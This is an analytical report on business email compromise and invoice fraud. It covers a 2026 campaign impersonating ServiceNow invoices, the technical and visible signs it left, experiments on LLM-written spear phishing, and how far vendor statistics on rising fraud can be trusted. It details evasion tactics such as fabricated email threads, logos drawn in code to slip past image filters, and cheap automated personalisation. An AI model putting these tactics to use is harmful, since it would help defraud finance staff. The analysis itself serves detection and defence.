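*Phishing detection in multitasking contexts* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports two online experiments in which people looked for phishing emails while doing a memory task. The more they had to remember, the worse they were at spotting phishing. A reminder to watch for phishing improved their performance and partly offset the effect of the memory load. A university press release, *Multitasking Raises Risk of Phishing, UAlbany Study Finds* (Parker, 2025), puts the number of participants at nearly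 1,000.

Lu and colleagues also compared emails that offered a gain with emails that threatened a loss, which is roughly the difference between a false discount and a final demand. The reminder mattered more for the offers. Parker writes that threatening emails made people more vigilant even without a reminder, but Binghamton University quotes a co-author of the study as saying that such emails are the "hardest to detect". The experiments support warning busy staff, but they don't establish which kind of deadline is more dangerous.

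Participants in a laboratory have to work within a real time limit, but a clerk is free to ignore a deadline that a fraudster merely claims exists. The laboratory results therefore apply best to a clerk who believes the deadline, or who was already short of time when the email arrived. Clerks are probably often short of time on Friday afternoons.

Clicking a link is also much easier than paying an invoice, which takes several steps and often a second person. *Modeling Behavioral Signals in Job Scams* (2026) is unusual because it measures payment, but it covers job seekers rather than finance staff. Of 37 people who had encountered a suspicious job offer, 16 had paid, and the payments were highly concentrated among offers that involved urgency. With so few people, this is only weak evidence that urgency makes people pay. Scammers may also press hardest when someone already seems likely to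 pay, and people who lost money may remember the pressure better.

### Overlap with Ghost Executive

Many attacks probably fit both Ghost Executive and Deadline Deception. SecurityInfoWatch describes a Deadline Deception attack sequence that includes a faked executive approval or an invented email history, and it lists "CEO approved" among the phrases that create urgency. Either pattern can also occur alone. Crimson Kingsnake's first emails contained overdue notices but didn't mention an executive. A fake invoice with a director's forged signature and thirty days to pay would be Ghost Executive only.

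When a fraudster uses both, the two lies support each other. The director seems to have approved the refrigeration repair last week, and the contractor is now complaining that nobody has paid. The clerk appears to have caused the delay, and phoning the director would draw attention to it.

Many people would find the call uncomfortable anyway. Eftsure's *When instinct isn't enough* reports a survey of 1,015 Australians in which only 25% said they would feel comfortable questioning a suspicious payment request from a senior executive. Eftsure sells protection against payment fraud, and what people say in a survey may differ from what they do. But if the figure is roughly right, some employees who rightly suspect a request won't question it. CommBank's *Smarter than your boss?* (2026), based on an experiment with 1,126 Australian employees, managers and business owners, reports that employees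 were more likely than senior managers to spot a scam.

Adding a deadline to a faked approval may not make the fraud more successful. *A Survey on the Principles of Persuasion as a Social Engineering Strategy* (2024) describes one study in which people were worst at detecting phishing emails that used authority, and another in which authority combined with scarcity (a limited opportunity or limited time to act) aroused the most suspicion. Tóth and colleagues found that combining features helped, by about 15% in relative terms for the best combination, but they single out helpfulness, an internal sender and personal details as the effective features, not authority or urgency.

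## A campaign of August 2026 that used both methods

On Friday 31 July 2026, fraudsters registered a domain resembling ServiceNow's, with the name "service-nowinc". By the following Monday, they were emailing companies' accounts payable departments, posing as the companies' leaders and approving a fake ServiceNow invoice. Microsoft detected more than a million of these emails between 3 and 5 August and published its account on 10 September.

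The fraudsters asked for nearly $50,000 by ACH. They sent 87.7% of the emails to users in the United States, and their targets included consumer goods companies and firms that provide IT services or business advice. The supposed approver was one of the target's executives, such as its chief executive, chief financial officer or president. The fraudsters also impersonated ServiceNow, but Microsoft found no evidence that ServiceNow had been compromised or was involved.

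This was a large campaign even by Microsoft's standards. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) singles out an automated BEC campaign that reached more than 67,000 users at 42,000 organisations in under three hours. The August total isn't directly comparable, because it counts emails rather than users, and a company could receive several emails. Microsoft doesn't report how many companies the August campaign targeted or how many of the emails its filters stopped. The campaign took place a month after the period Trustmi analysed, so Trustmi's 597 attempts don't include it.

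Nobody has reported how many recipients paid. Microsoft gives no figure for victims or losses, and neither does Sublime, an email security company that analysed one of the messages. Even if only one email in every 100,000 had led to a payment, which is an invented rate, the fraudsters would have collected about $500,000.

### One message, part by part

Sublime's analysis, *Fake W-9 leaves evidence of multiple financial fraud attacks*, came out on the same day as Microsoft's. Its author, Kyle Eaton, examined an email with four messages in it and two attached documents. The fraudsters had invented all of it. Somebody opening the email would have seen the newest message first:

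1. A colleague, whose name is real, approves the payment.
2. A ServiceNow employee complains that the payment is late.
3. The same colleague confirms to ServiceNow that the company is expecting an invoice, and asks for it to go to the person now reading the email.
4. A senior ServiceNow executive writes that the company has recently started using a ServiceNow analytics product and will soon get a bill.

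The attachments were an invoice and a W-9, both in ServiceNow's name.

The approval at the top fits Ghost Executive because of the third message, which shows the colleague dealing with ServiceNow earlier and so makes the purchase seem settled before the clerk heard of it. Without that message, the approval would fit as poorly as those from Crimson Kingsnake's fake executives. Eaton mostly calls this colleague an employee but in one place an executive, so the colleague may not have been senior enough for Ghost Executive. The approver in Microsoft's samples clearly was, as a chief executive or someone of similar rank.

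The invoice is the false paperwork that Deadline Deception requires. It would count towards Ghost Executive too if it had a forged signature or approval stamp, but neither Eaton nor Microsoft mentions one. The invoices Microsoft saw did name an executive, but in the section for the customer's details, which only shows who is supposed to receive the bill.

The complaint about late payment supplies the false deadline, but it fits the conversation badly. Eaton writes that it "loses the plot a bit", because in the previous message the colleague was still telling ServiceNow where to send the invoice. None of the invented messages had a time on it, so the reader has to assume that several weeks passed between the two.

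The W-9 was also false paperwork, although everything written on it was true. Eaton found that all the information was publicly available, so a clerk who checked the form against public records would have found a match. Sublime's *Business email compromise fake invoice 16800* describes a similar fraud, with an impersonated executive and an overdue invoice, in which the W-9 had a fake social security number and the signature of a person who didn't exist. A company that checked the number against the name might have caught that form, but the same check wouldn't have caught the ServiceNow one. A W-9 also doesn't contain a bank account number, so even an accurate form doesn't show where the money will go.

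This message fits both patterns if the colleague was senior enough. Scholten's *Hiding a $50,000 BEC financial fraud in a fake email thread* describes a similar, earlier attack on an accounts payable employee at a major university in January 2025. It used a $50,000 invoice, a W-9, a reminder supposedly sent 20 days later and an invented reply from a coworker. The reply said the invoice had gone to the wrong person and suggested forwarding it to the right one. This attack fits Deadline Deception but not Ghost Executive, because no leader approved anything.

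### How the accounts fit together

Microsoft and Eaton don't mention each other, and Eaton gives no date for the email. Their samples probably belong to one campaign, because two unrelated groups would be unlikely to share so many addresses and domains. Both found the ServiceNow lookalike domain and a second new domain, Domainlify, which the fraudsters used to receive replies. The address that sent Eaton's sample, at a Japanese company's domain, is also one of nine sender addresses on Microsoft's list. Both accounts also include the same contact address from the fake invoice.

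IRONSCALES's *ServiceNow ACH invoice issue date predates lookalike domain* describes a third sample, which went to a senior accountant at a group of home-services companies. The email used the same two domains, and replies went to the same Domainlify address as in Eaton's sample. The fraudsters had registered the domains less than 13 minutes apart and sent the email three days and eight hours later, which is consistent with Microsoft's dates.

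The samples differ in ways that affect how well each fits Trustmi's definitions:

| | Microsoft | Eaton | IRONSCALES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supposed purchase | Annual subscription | Analytics product | Platform implementation |
| Invoice | In the email, with a PDF on request | Attached | In the email |
| Invented messages below the approval | Two | Three | Two |
| Sign of lateness | Some subject lines about a "due bill" | Complaint about late payment | Apology for a delay, and a due date already past |
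| W-9 | None described | Attached | None |

The approval appears in all three, but the deadline is much weaker in Microsoft's description. In the IRONSCALES sample, the fraudsters conveyed the deadline mostly through the invoice's dates. The invoice was due on the day it was issued, 29 days before they registered the lookalike domain, or about 2 July based on Microsoft's registration date. An accountant who opened the email in August would therefore have seen a bill that was already a month late, even without a final demand.

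Microsoft's samples also used accounts at several banks, while Eaton's invoice named GO2bank, a US online bank for consumers. Microsoft found that the story and the invoice numbers stayed largely the same while the details of each company changed. The fraudsters were evidently filling in a template, and Microsoft and Eaton saw signs in the emails' code that they had used AI to make it.

### What the W-9 revealed about earlier frauds

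PDF editing software often adds changes to the end of the file and leaves the old content in place, so an investigator can recover earlier versions that the reader doesn't see. Eaton recovered the earlier versions of the ServiceNow W-9 and found that it had begun as a scan of a blank form. Somebody had then filled it in for a company called Scaled Solutions USA, LLC, and later replaced those details with ServiceNow's.

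Sublime had also found other attacks with an invented conversation, a fake invoice and pressure to pay. The W-9s in those attacks named various other suppliers. When Eaton recovered the earlier versions of those forms, each had the same blank scan underneath, followed by the same Scaled Solutions details. So the fraudsters had kept reusing an old form instead of making a new one for each supplier they impersonated.

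Eaton takes this as a record of one adversary's past frauds. That is the simplest explanation, but criminals can sell or share a template, so several groups could have started from the same file. Eaton also concludes that the fraudsters had used the form in an earlier attack under the name Scaled Solutions, but it is unclear from the name alone whether they invented the company or impersonated a real one.

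ServiceNow was only one of the names in use. Blocking the two domains in August, or warning staff about ServiceNow invoices, would not have protected a company against the same form with another supplier's name on it. Software that recognised the old layers of the PDF could catch the next version, at least until the fraudsters learned to print the form to a clean file. It would not have caught the IRONSCALES sample, which had no attachment.

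### Did the emails lack technical signs?

Three companies examined the emails from the August campaign closely, so it is a good test of Trustmi's claim that such attacks may lack malware and other "traditional technical indicators of compromise", in SecurityInfoWatch's words.

The claim is right about malware, since none of the three reports any. The IRONSCALES sample had no malicious links either. Its three links all went to Microsoft help pages, and Microsoft's system had added them as part of a warning about an unfamiliar sender. The fraudsters had drawn the ServiceNow logo with code instead of inserting a picture, so a filter that compares images with known logos had no image to check. IRONSCALES's content analysis didn't flag the wording either.

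The email also passed authentication, the standard checks on whether a message comes from the domain in its sender address. It did come from that domain, which belonged to a European insurance provider with no connection to the accountant's company or to ServiceNow. The fraudsters had sent it through the insurer's account with an email delivery service, but IRONSCALES couldn't establish how. Like a bank account validation service, authentication confirmed that the address was real, but not that its owner had any authority to approve the invoice. Microsoft's filter rated the message as not spam and delivered it to the inbox.

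But there were plenty of other signs, and the accountant could have seen several of them without special software. The clearest was that the sender's name was an executive's but the address belonged to an unrelated organisation. Pressing "reply" would have brought up a different address, at Domainlify, again with the executive's name beside it in the samples Microsoft and Eaton describe. The University of Montana's *Invoice Scams (Fabricated Email Threads)* recommends starting with the address that sent the message and ignoring names in the quoted text. In this campaign, that check would have been enough to raise the alarm, provided the accountant knew the executive's real address.

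The invented conversation had visible faults too. Microsoft found that the quoted messages lacked the date, recipient and subject that a genuine forwarded email normally shows. They also weren't indented as older messages usually are, though this is a weaker sign because email programs display conversations differently. Some subject lines misspelled "payment".

The story also contradicted itself. In Microsoft's example, the fake chief executive first told ServiceNow to send the invoice straight to accounts payable, with "no need to copy me", but the invoice then arrived from the chief executive. A clerk would have to read the whole thread to notice, and the approval at the top makes that seem unnecessary. The line about copying is also suspicious. IRONSCALES found much the same request in its own sample and points out that it discourages the reader from asking the executive about the payment.

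A clerk might also wonder why a large software company wanted nearly $50,000 paid into a consumer bank account. This is easy to spot if the invoice names the bank, as Eaton's did, but if it gives only a routing number, the clerk has to look the number up. Searching the clerk's mailbox for the earlier messages is less conclusive here than it was at the healthcare organisation. Most of them had supposedly passed between the executive and ServiceNow, so the executive's mailbox would be the place to look.

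Other signs were hidden from a clerk or would have taken unusual curiosity to find. Registration dates are public, but few people paying an invoice will look up the age of the supplier's domain. Software can do it automatically, but it has to check the right domain. The insurer's address did not use the fraudsters' new domains, which appeared in the reply address, the quoted messages and the invoice's contact details. A filter that checked only the age of the sender's domain would have missed them. The comments in the emails' code and the old versions of the W-9 were invisible in normal use.

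Software also has the advantage of being able to compare emails across companies. The accountant saw only one message about one invoice, while Microsoft could see that the same invoice, with different names on it, was going to companies all over the United States. IRONSCALES found nothing when it analyzed the text of its sample, but caught it partly through information from its other customers and partly because the executive's name appeared with an address that didn't match.

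Trustmi's claim about traditional technical indicators is therefore too broad. Microsoft's account ends with a list headed "indicators of compromise", which contains the two domains and ten email addresses, all traditional technical indicators. Microsoft published the list five weeks after the campaign, too late to help the first recipients much. The emails did lack the signs that many filters look for on arrival, such as a dangerous attachment, a malicious link or a failed authentication check.

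Trustmi's related premise, that each item can look genuine alone, holds for the documents but not for the email addresses. The W-9 was accurate, and in the IRONSCALES sample the invoice's charges added up to the cent and the supplier's postal address was ServiceNow's real one. Someone reviewing either document without looking at the email addresses could easily have accepted it. The invoice's impossible date came to light only through a comparison with the domain's registration record, the kind of cross-checking Trustmi recommends. The sender's address, on the first line of the email, was recognizably wrong without any comparison with the other documents.

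## What AI adds to these frauds, and how anyone can tell

Neither Ghost Executive nor Deadline Deception requires AI. Abnormal described Crimson Kingsnake's forged email chains and false overdue invoices on 3 November 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT came out. AI could still matter in three ways, and each needs different evidence:

1. Fraudsters used AI in a particular attack. Traces in the email's code could show this, or records from the fraudster's computer.
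2. AI made the attack more convincing. To show this, somebody has to compare how people respond to a fraud made with AI and a similar one made without it.
3. AI made such attacks more common. This takes a consistent count over several years that records which attacks involved AI, plus some reason to think that fraudsters would otherwise have sent fewer.

Evidence for one of these claims doesn't establish the others. A fraudster might use a chatbot to write an email no better than their own, or to write a better one in place of an email they would have sent anyway.

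### What Trustmi's figures can show

Trustmi's analysts graded the 597 attempts for sophistication. They rated nearly all of them medium to high and gave about two-thirds, or roughly 400, the highest grade. According to SecurityInfoWatch, Trustmi says the grade reflects how convincingly the fraudsters constructed an attack, not how often they used generative AI. An attack made carefully with a PDF editor and no AI could therefore get the highest grade.

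The grade doesn't show that AI made attacks more convincing either, because that would require separate grades for attacks with and without AI. It may partly reflect which attacks reach Trustmi's analysts, since ordinary email filters probably stop many crude ones first.

In its analysis, Trustmi directly alleges AI use only where it lists "AI executive impersonation" among the common variations of Ghost Executive. SecurityInfoWatch gives no count for this variation and doesn't explain how the analysts recognised AI.

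Elsewhere Trustmi relies on what people expect. Its March announcement, carried by Financial IT, says that AI-driven fraud is "accelerating in scale and sophistication" and cites the 93% of businesses that expect daily AI-powered attacks. Trustmi's *Employees are confident they can spot payment fraud* (2026), a press release about a survey, reports that 84% of employees expect AI-generated impersonation to get past them. These worries may be reasonable, but the figures don't measure how many attacks involved AI.

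### Traces in the August emails

The August campaign offers more direct evidence. The code behind an email with an elaborate layout can include comments, which are notes that email programs don't display. Eaton found one before each of the four invented messages, with a number and a short description of the message, such as who was approving or following up. He took these comments for remnants of a prompt to a language model and concluded "with relative certainty" that the fraudsters had generated the thread with AI.

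The comments could also be part of the model's answer, since chatbots often label the sections of code they write. Either way, they suggest that AI wrote the code. A human programmer might label sections too, but a fraudster has little reason to outline the scam in code that goes to the victim, unless the template was for sale and buyers needed instructions. The campaign that Mimecast found in 2025 had similar labels.

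Microsoft saw long comments, labelled sections and very uniform construction across its samples. It also lists em dashes and rows of equals signs as signs of AI, but these are much weaker evidence because people used both long before chatbots existed. Microsoft cautions that the signs don't show how much of the campaign's content AI generated.

That caution matters because the traces are in the code, which makes them better evidence that AI built the layout than that it invented the story. A model could have written everything, or the fraudsters could have written the messages themselves and used it only to make them look like a forwarded conversation. Eaton thinks the fraudsters may have used a real email from a different attack as the template.

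Other parts of the campaign look like human work, such as the reused W-9 and the misspelling of "payment", which a language model would be unlikely to make unless asked to. Ordinary mail-merge software can put new names into a template, so the fraudsters may have needed AI only to make the template.

The fraudsters therefore probably used AI, but nobody knows whether it made the emails more convincing, because nobody has a version written without it to compare. Counting traces like these wouldn't reliably show how often fraudsters use AI, because copying plain text out of a chatbot leaves no comments behind, and a fraudster who notices the comments can delete them.

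### Faked calls

AI probably helps criminals more with phone calls than with emails. Almost anyone can write an email in a chief executive's name, but few criminals could imitate the executive's voice without it well enough to fool an employee who knows that voice.

The largest alleged example here is the theft of about $129 million described in a New York indictment. The U.S. Department of Justice calls the technology "super intelligence", a term that usually means AI that far surpasses humans, but the department uses it for software that mimics voices and faces. Its press release doesn't name the tools, as the website Bot Mutiny points out in *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026).

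*A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer* (Heaton, 2026) lists some of the reported losses, including nearly $5 million from a Missouri hospital system and about $11.5 million from a British technology company. Heaton, a consultant, argues that the fraud worked because the companies let a convincing voice authorise a payment, not because the fakes were perfect. That is an opinion about a case that hasn't come to trial, and lawyers for one defendant deny the charges. But Rimasauskas obtained a similar sum from Facebook and Google by 2015 using emails and forged documents, so thefts of this size don't require AI.

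### The FBI's first figures

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report*, which covers complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), is the first to give figures for AI. It lists 22,364 AI-related complaints, with losses of about $893 million. Only 135 of those complaints, with losses of about $30 million, involved business email compromise (BEC). They made up about 0.5% of the 24,768 BEC complaints the center received and 1% of the roughly $3.05 billion in BEC losses.

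| Type of crime, 2025 | AI-related losses | All reported losses | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $632.0 million | $8,648.6 million | 7.3% |
| Confidence and romance scams | $19.0 million | $929.3 million | 2.0% |
| Business email compromise | $30.3 million | $3,046.6 million | 1.0% |
| Tech and customer support scams | $19.5 million | $2,134.7 million | 0.9% |
| All crimes | $893.3 million | $20,877 million | 4.3% |

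The FBI labels a complaint "AI Related" if it mentions AI. The 1% is therefore the share of BEC losses reported in such complaints, and it leaves out cases where victims didn't notice that AI was used.

If a company paid one of the fake ServiceNow invoices and complained to the FBI, it probably wouldn't mention AI. Its staff would have seen a bill and an approval from their chief executive, while the signs of AI were in code they had no reason to open. A faked call is easier to recognise afterwards, because the real chief executive will deny making it and the employee will remember the voice. The 135 complaints may therefore include a disproportionate number of calls, though the FBI doesn't separate calls from emails.

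The average loss in AI-related BEC complaints was about $224,000, compared with $123,000 for all BEC complaints. Faked calls may lead to larger payments, but a few very large losses among the 135 AI-related complaints could also explain the difference.

The New York case is another reason to suspect an undercount. Prosecutors say the alleged thefts ran from 2024 to 2026. If the scheme took even a quarter of the $129 million in 2025, it alone exceeded the FBI's total for AI-related BEC losses that year. The comparison is rough because some victims were outside the United States and may never have complained to the FBI.

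SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026), an article about the report, calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". The true total is probably higher, but the figure isn't strictly a floor, because the label can also cover frauds that didn't use AI. A victim may wrongly blame AI, or a complaint about an investment scam may mention AI only because the fraudster was selling shares in an AI company.

The FBI draws too strong a conclusion from the investment figures. It writes that the gap between $632 million and more than $8 billion demonstrates that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. Many victims probably don't, but the gap would be just as wide if most investment fraudsters didn't use AI. The complaints can't show AI's real share of BEC either, which could be far above 1%.

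### Experiments with AI-written phishing

Researchers have tested whether AI makes fraud more convincing by sending people emails written by AI and by humans and counting the clicks. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest experiment to compare personalised emails of both kinds, which sent simulated phishing to 7,741 people at a university as part of its awareness training.

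Some recipients got a generic email and others got a personalised one. For the AI-personalised emails, the researchers' software started with only the recipient's email address, searched the web for it and took the first five results. A language model picked out what related to the recipient and compiled a short profile, which another model used to write the email. The researchers also wrote personalised emails by hand to a randomly chosen group.

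Generic emails drew clicks from 3.9% of recipients, with little difference between those written by a person and those written by a model. Emails personalised by AI drew clicks from 10.0%, and emails personalised by people who had researched the target drew clicks from 24.2%. People with a low to medium amount of public information about them clicked most often, so a small online presence offers little protection.

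The other recent comparison had a different result. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, divided 101 volunteers into four groups:

| Email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary scam email | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| Written by AI with human help | 56% |

Although AI and the experts had matching results, the experiment was small enough that it could easily have missed a substantial difference between them. If the groups were about equal in size, each had around 25 people, and the margin of error on a result of 54% would be almost 20 percentage points either way. Both still clearly did much better than an ordinary scam email.

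Several things could explain why AI matched people in only one of the experiments. Heiding and colleagues mainly used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were leading commercial models when the group first published its results in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024). Czybik and colleagues ran open models on their own computers, as a criminal avoiding attention might, and did not try to get the best performance from them. The volunteers in the smaller study had told the researchers where they worked or studied and in what field, which made them easier to research. They had signed up to receive what they thought were targeted marketing emails, so they had reason to expect messages from strangers.

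Both experiments probably understate what a criminal could do with AI by late 2026. Older results suggest that the gap between AI and human authors can narrow quickly. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), emails by GPT-4 drew clicks from 30% to 44% of recipients, compared with 69% to 79% for emails that people wrote using a set of persuasion rules. A year later, *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) tested about 9,000 employees of an educational organisation with emails that seemed to come from inside it, and the AI-written emails were at least as effective as those written by people.

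None of these researchers tested a fake invoice or counted payments, and for good reason. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) had people rate emails instead of sending them to real targets, because a direct test raises "substantial ethical concerns", and tricking companies into paying would raise more. But this leaves a large gap in the evidence, because clicking a link is much easier than paying an invoice.

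Czybik and colleagues personalised emails with facts they had gathered about each recipient, whereas the August fraudsters seem mainly to have changed the names in a template. Such a template is closer to the generic emails at the university, where AI had no clear advantage over people. AI may mainly have saved the fraudsters time, or helped people who couldn't have written fluent business English or built a neat invoice themselves.

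### Whether AI has made these frauds more common

These figures don't show that AI has made these frauds more common. The FBI has only one year of figures, and even if the number of AI-related reports rises next year, part of the increase may come from victims who have learned to mention AI. Trustmi saw far more attempts in 2026 than in 2025, but SecurityInfoWatch doesn't report how many were AI-assisted in either year.

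There is better evidence that AI makes these frauds cheaper to attempt. Czybik and colleagues put the cost of personalisation at about three cents an email. At that price, researching and writing a million emails would cost $30,000, less than the fraudsters asked for in a single ServiceNow invoice. Heiding and colleagues estimate that automation could make large phishing campaigns up to 50 times as profitable. They also cite an earlier simulation in which phishing paid so badly that only people with a strong taste for risk would do it. If that was right, lower costs could attract people who are less willing to take risks.

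Fraudsters may not respond in proportion to the incentive these estimates describe. Besides writing the emails, the August group needed domains, at least nine sender addresses and accounts at several banks to receive the money. If bank accounts are the hardest of these to get, cheaper writing would let fraudsters send many more emails but not collect many more payments.

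## Whether payment fraud attempts really rose fivefold

If AI has made payment fraud cheaper to attempt, companies should be seeing more of it. Trustmi counted 119 attempts in the first half of 2025 and 597 in the first half of 2026, an increase from fewer than five a week to about 23.

SecurityInfoWatch calls these "observed" attempts, so Trustmi's count depends on how often criminals try, how many payments its software monitors, and how much of the fraud it recognises. SecurityInfoWatch gives no figures for the last two.

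Chance is the easiest explanation to rule out. If the attempts were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true ratio would be about 4.1 to 6.1. But fraudsters send many emails at once, so attempts tend to arrive in groups. With groups of ten, the interval would widen to between 2.7 and 9.3, and even the low end would be a large increase in the attempts Trustmi saw.

### What the 597 attempts were

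SecurityInfoWatch gives counts for three groups:

| Group | Attempts, first half of 2026 | Share of all 597 |
|---|---|---|
| Ghost Executive | About 255 | 43% |
| Fabricated thread with a fake invoice | 193 | 32% |
| Deadline Deception | About 97 | 16% |

The shares can't be added, because one attempt may belong to several groups. The two named threats cover only the 255 Ghost Executive attempts if every Deadline Deception attempt also had a faked executive approval, and 352 attempts if none did. That is between 43% and 59% of the 597 attempts Trustmi saw. The 193 attempts with a thread and an invoice could be mostly Ghost Executive attempts, or they could all fall outside both named threats, since the three groups add up to 545 and would fit within the 597 without overlapping.

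Seven of Trustmi's nine attack patterns included fake invoices, but the share of attempts that included one could be higher or lower than seven-ninths, because some patterns may cover many more attempts than others.

Trustmi saw 478 more attempts than a year earlier, and Deadline Deception can account for at most 97 of them, about a fifth. At least 245 attempts in 2026 fell under neither name. There were only 119 attempts of any kind in early 2025, so attempts under neither name at least doubled too.

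This makes it unlikely that the whole rise came from criminals adopting two new tricks. Either several kinds of payment fraud grew together, or Trustmi began to see more of each kind, for example because it had more customers.

Trustmi calls Deadline Deception its fastest-growing pattern, which is probably true but not very informative, because any increase from near zero is large in percentage terms. Attempts grew nearly fiftyfold if Trustmi saw two in early 2025 and 97-fold if it saw one, so a single misfiled email could roughly double the growth figure.

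### More customers or better software

Trustmi's count is roughly the number of companies it monitors, multiplied by the number of fraud attempts each company faces and the share of those attempts its software catches. Only the number of attempts per company reflects criminal activity.

Suppose, hypothetically, that Trustmi had 100 customers in early 2025 and caught 40% of the attempts against them. Its count of 119 would then mean about three attempts per customer. If a year later it had 200 customers and caught 60%, its count of 597 would mean about five per customer. Attempts per customer would have risen about 1.7 times, and the rest of the fivefold increase would have come from having more customers and catching a larger share of attempts.

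Other assumptions give very different answers:

| Customers (all assumptions invented) | Share of attempts caught | Underlying rise per customer |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | 5.0 times |
| Up by half | Unchanged | 3.3 times |
| Doubled | Unchanged | 2.5 times |
| Doubled | Up by half | 1.7 times |
| Tripled | Up by half | 1.1 times |

Better detection alone could explain the whole fivefold rise only if Trustmi had been missing at least four in five attempts in early 2025, because no software can catch more than all of them.

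Growth in customers is easier to believe. In its March press release, Trustmi (2026) says that its staff grew by 51% in a year and that much of the investment went into sales. It started a programme for resellers and other partners in February and connected its software to Mimecast's email security. It also says that customers often find and stop fraud within days of installing the product, so a new customer could add to the count almost immediately. Insight Partners' *How Trustmi uses AI to make sure every dollar goes where it* (2026), a profile by one of the company's investors, says Trustmi "has expanded rapidly". None of this gives the number of customers in either year.

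Trustmi protects more than $240 billion in payments a year, which allows a rough check. An announcement about a cybersecurity award, apparently from autumn 2025, gives what appears to be a running total of over $300 billion of spending and 30 million transactions protected. At $240 billion a year, Trustmi would have passed $300 billion in fifteen months. But it had launched publicly more than two years earlier, so the annual value of the payments it protected must have been much lower for much of that time.

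The same figures suggest that growth in payments doesn't explain the whole rise. For volume alone to produce a fivefold increase, Trustmi would have had to be monitoring only about $48 billion a year in early 2025. Starting from that rate, it could hardly have reached a total of $300 billion by the autumn. This calculation assumes that "spend" in one announcement means the same as "payments" in the other, and that the total excludes old payments the software analysed when a customer installed it.

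If those assumptions hold, the average transaction was worth about $10,000, and Trustmi now monitors around 12 million transactions in six months. The 597 attempts would be about one for every 20,000 payments. This rate would be a much better measure than the raw count, but there is no matching figure for early 2025.

### What counts as an attempt

SecurityInfoWatch describes the 597 as "intent-driven payment fraud attack attempts" and doesn't define the phrase. It presumably excludes honest mistakes such as a duplicate invoice, but someone still had to decide which suspicious payments were deliberate fraud.

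Gabay told Insight Partners that the software marks payments green, yellow or red, where yellow is suspicious and red is a planned fraud that Trustmi will block. If the count includes only red payments, it depends on how Trustmi separates red from yellow. If analysts became more confident about calling a forged invoice a fraud, they would record more attempts from the same emails. They would also find more Deadline Deception once they had a category for it. SecurityInfoWatch doesn't report whether Trustmi reclassified the 2025 attempts under its new categories.

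Trustmi's own survey suggests that the 2025 count was narrow. Albany CEO's *One-Third of Organizations Say Finance & Security Disconnect Contributed to Fraud* (2025) reports that 15.7% of the 525 finance and cybersecurity leaders polled, all at companies with at least $1 billion in revenue, said they faced attacks weekly or more often. If each of these roughly 82 people spoke for a different company, those companies alone would have seen more than 2,100 attempts in six months, roughly eighteen times what Trustmi counted across all its customers in the first half of 2025.

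The two numbers needn't conflict. People answering a survey may count every crude phishing email, while Trustmi may count only attempts that got past the email filter and that an analyst confirmed. Trustmi may also have had few customers. But if the 119 were selected from a much larger number of suspicious requests, a modest change in how Trustmi selected them could change the total a lot. Out of 10,000 suspicious requests, for example, confirming 1.2% as fraud would give 120 attempts, and confirming 6% would give 600.

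The missing success rate also matters. Suppose 5% of the attempts in early 2025 had led to a payment, but only 1% a year later, perhaps because the extra attempts were careless. Six attempts would have succeeded in each period, so the fivefold rise would have meant more work for accounts payable staff but no additional victims.

### Where the 260 attacks belong

SecureWorld doesn't say when the 260 attacks in Trustmi's earlier analysis took place, so that count can't be used as a third point between 119 and 597.

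*Fraud is Now 'Pre-Approved'*, a blog post by the invoicing software company Invoice Gini, cites a 2026 Trustmi report for the 260 attempts. It also repeats the figure that 93% of businesses expect daily AI-driven attacks. Trustmi's press release of 23 March 2026 gives the same figure and already cites a *2026 Payment Fraud Benchmark Report*. If these are all the same report, as seems likely, Trustmi had finished collecting the 260 attempts by then.

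The trend depends heavily on when Trustmi started collecting the 260 attempts. If they were all the attempts from 2025, then 119 came in the first half and 141 in the second, so Trustmi's count was nearly flat for a year and then more than quadrupled within six months. If all 260 came from the second half of 2025, the count went from 119 to 260 to 597, roughly doubling every half-year. A sudden jump would suggest a cause such as a new detection method or a few very large customers, while steady doubling would look more like gradual growth in crime or in Trustmi's business. Any of the 260 that date from early 2026 are probably already included in the 597.

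The 260 cases may not be a complete count for any period. Trustmi could have picked them as good examples, and it may have been counting something slightly different from fraud attempts. SecureWorld says that most of the 260 went undetected, and Invoice Gini writes that banks approved 90% of the fraudulent transactions. An attempt that a clerk catches never reaches the bank but is still an attempt, so if Invoice Gini is right, many of the 260 got further than they had to in order to count as attempts. They don't belong in the series until Trustmi gives their dates and explains how it chose them.

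### One campaign or a million emails

SecurityInfoWatch calls the same 597 events both "attempts" and "incidents", and doesn't say when several emails count as one event. Smalley describes the ServiceNow campaign in August as a single campaign of more than a million emails, so it could fairly be counted as one event or as more than a million.

Suppose the campaign sent three emails to each of 40 Trustmi customers. Trustmi could record one attempt if it counted attacking groups, 40 if it counted targeted companies, or 120 if it counted emails. The last figure is higher than Trustmi's total for the first half of 2025.

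Counting companies is probably the most useful for a finance department, which wants to know how likely it is to be a target. Counting campaigns gives a better idea of how many criminals are active, and counting emails mostly measures how many addresses the fraudsters had.

A consistent rule would make the two halves comparable, but even then a change in the fraudsters' methods could affect the count. Software often groups identical emails into one campaign. If fraudsters start using templates that put a different executive and company in every message, the software may record each email as a separate attempt. The count would then rise without any more criminals or emails.

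### Other measures of the same crime

The FBI received 21,442 complaints of business email compromise in 2024 and 24,768 in 2025. These complaints come from people and companies, mostly in the United States, that chose to report a crime.

The Association for Financial Professionals (AFP), a body for corporate finance and treasury staff, surveys organisations instead. According to Nacha's *Business Email Compromise Attempts Rose Sharply in 2025, Report Finds* (2026), 74% of those surveyed experienced business email compromise (BEC) in 2025, up from 63% in 2024. The AFP's definition of BEC is broader than either of the threats Trustmi named. *The 2026 Payments Fraud Outlook*, also from the AFP, gives the example of a fraudster who got into a supplier's real email account and asked for a change of bank details, which would be neither Ghost Executive nor Deadline Deception.

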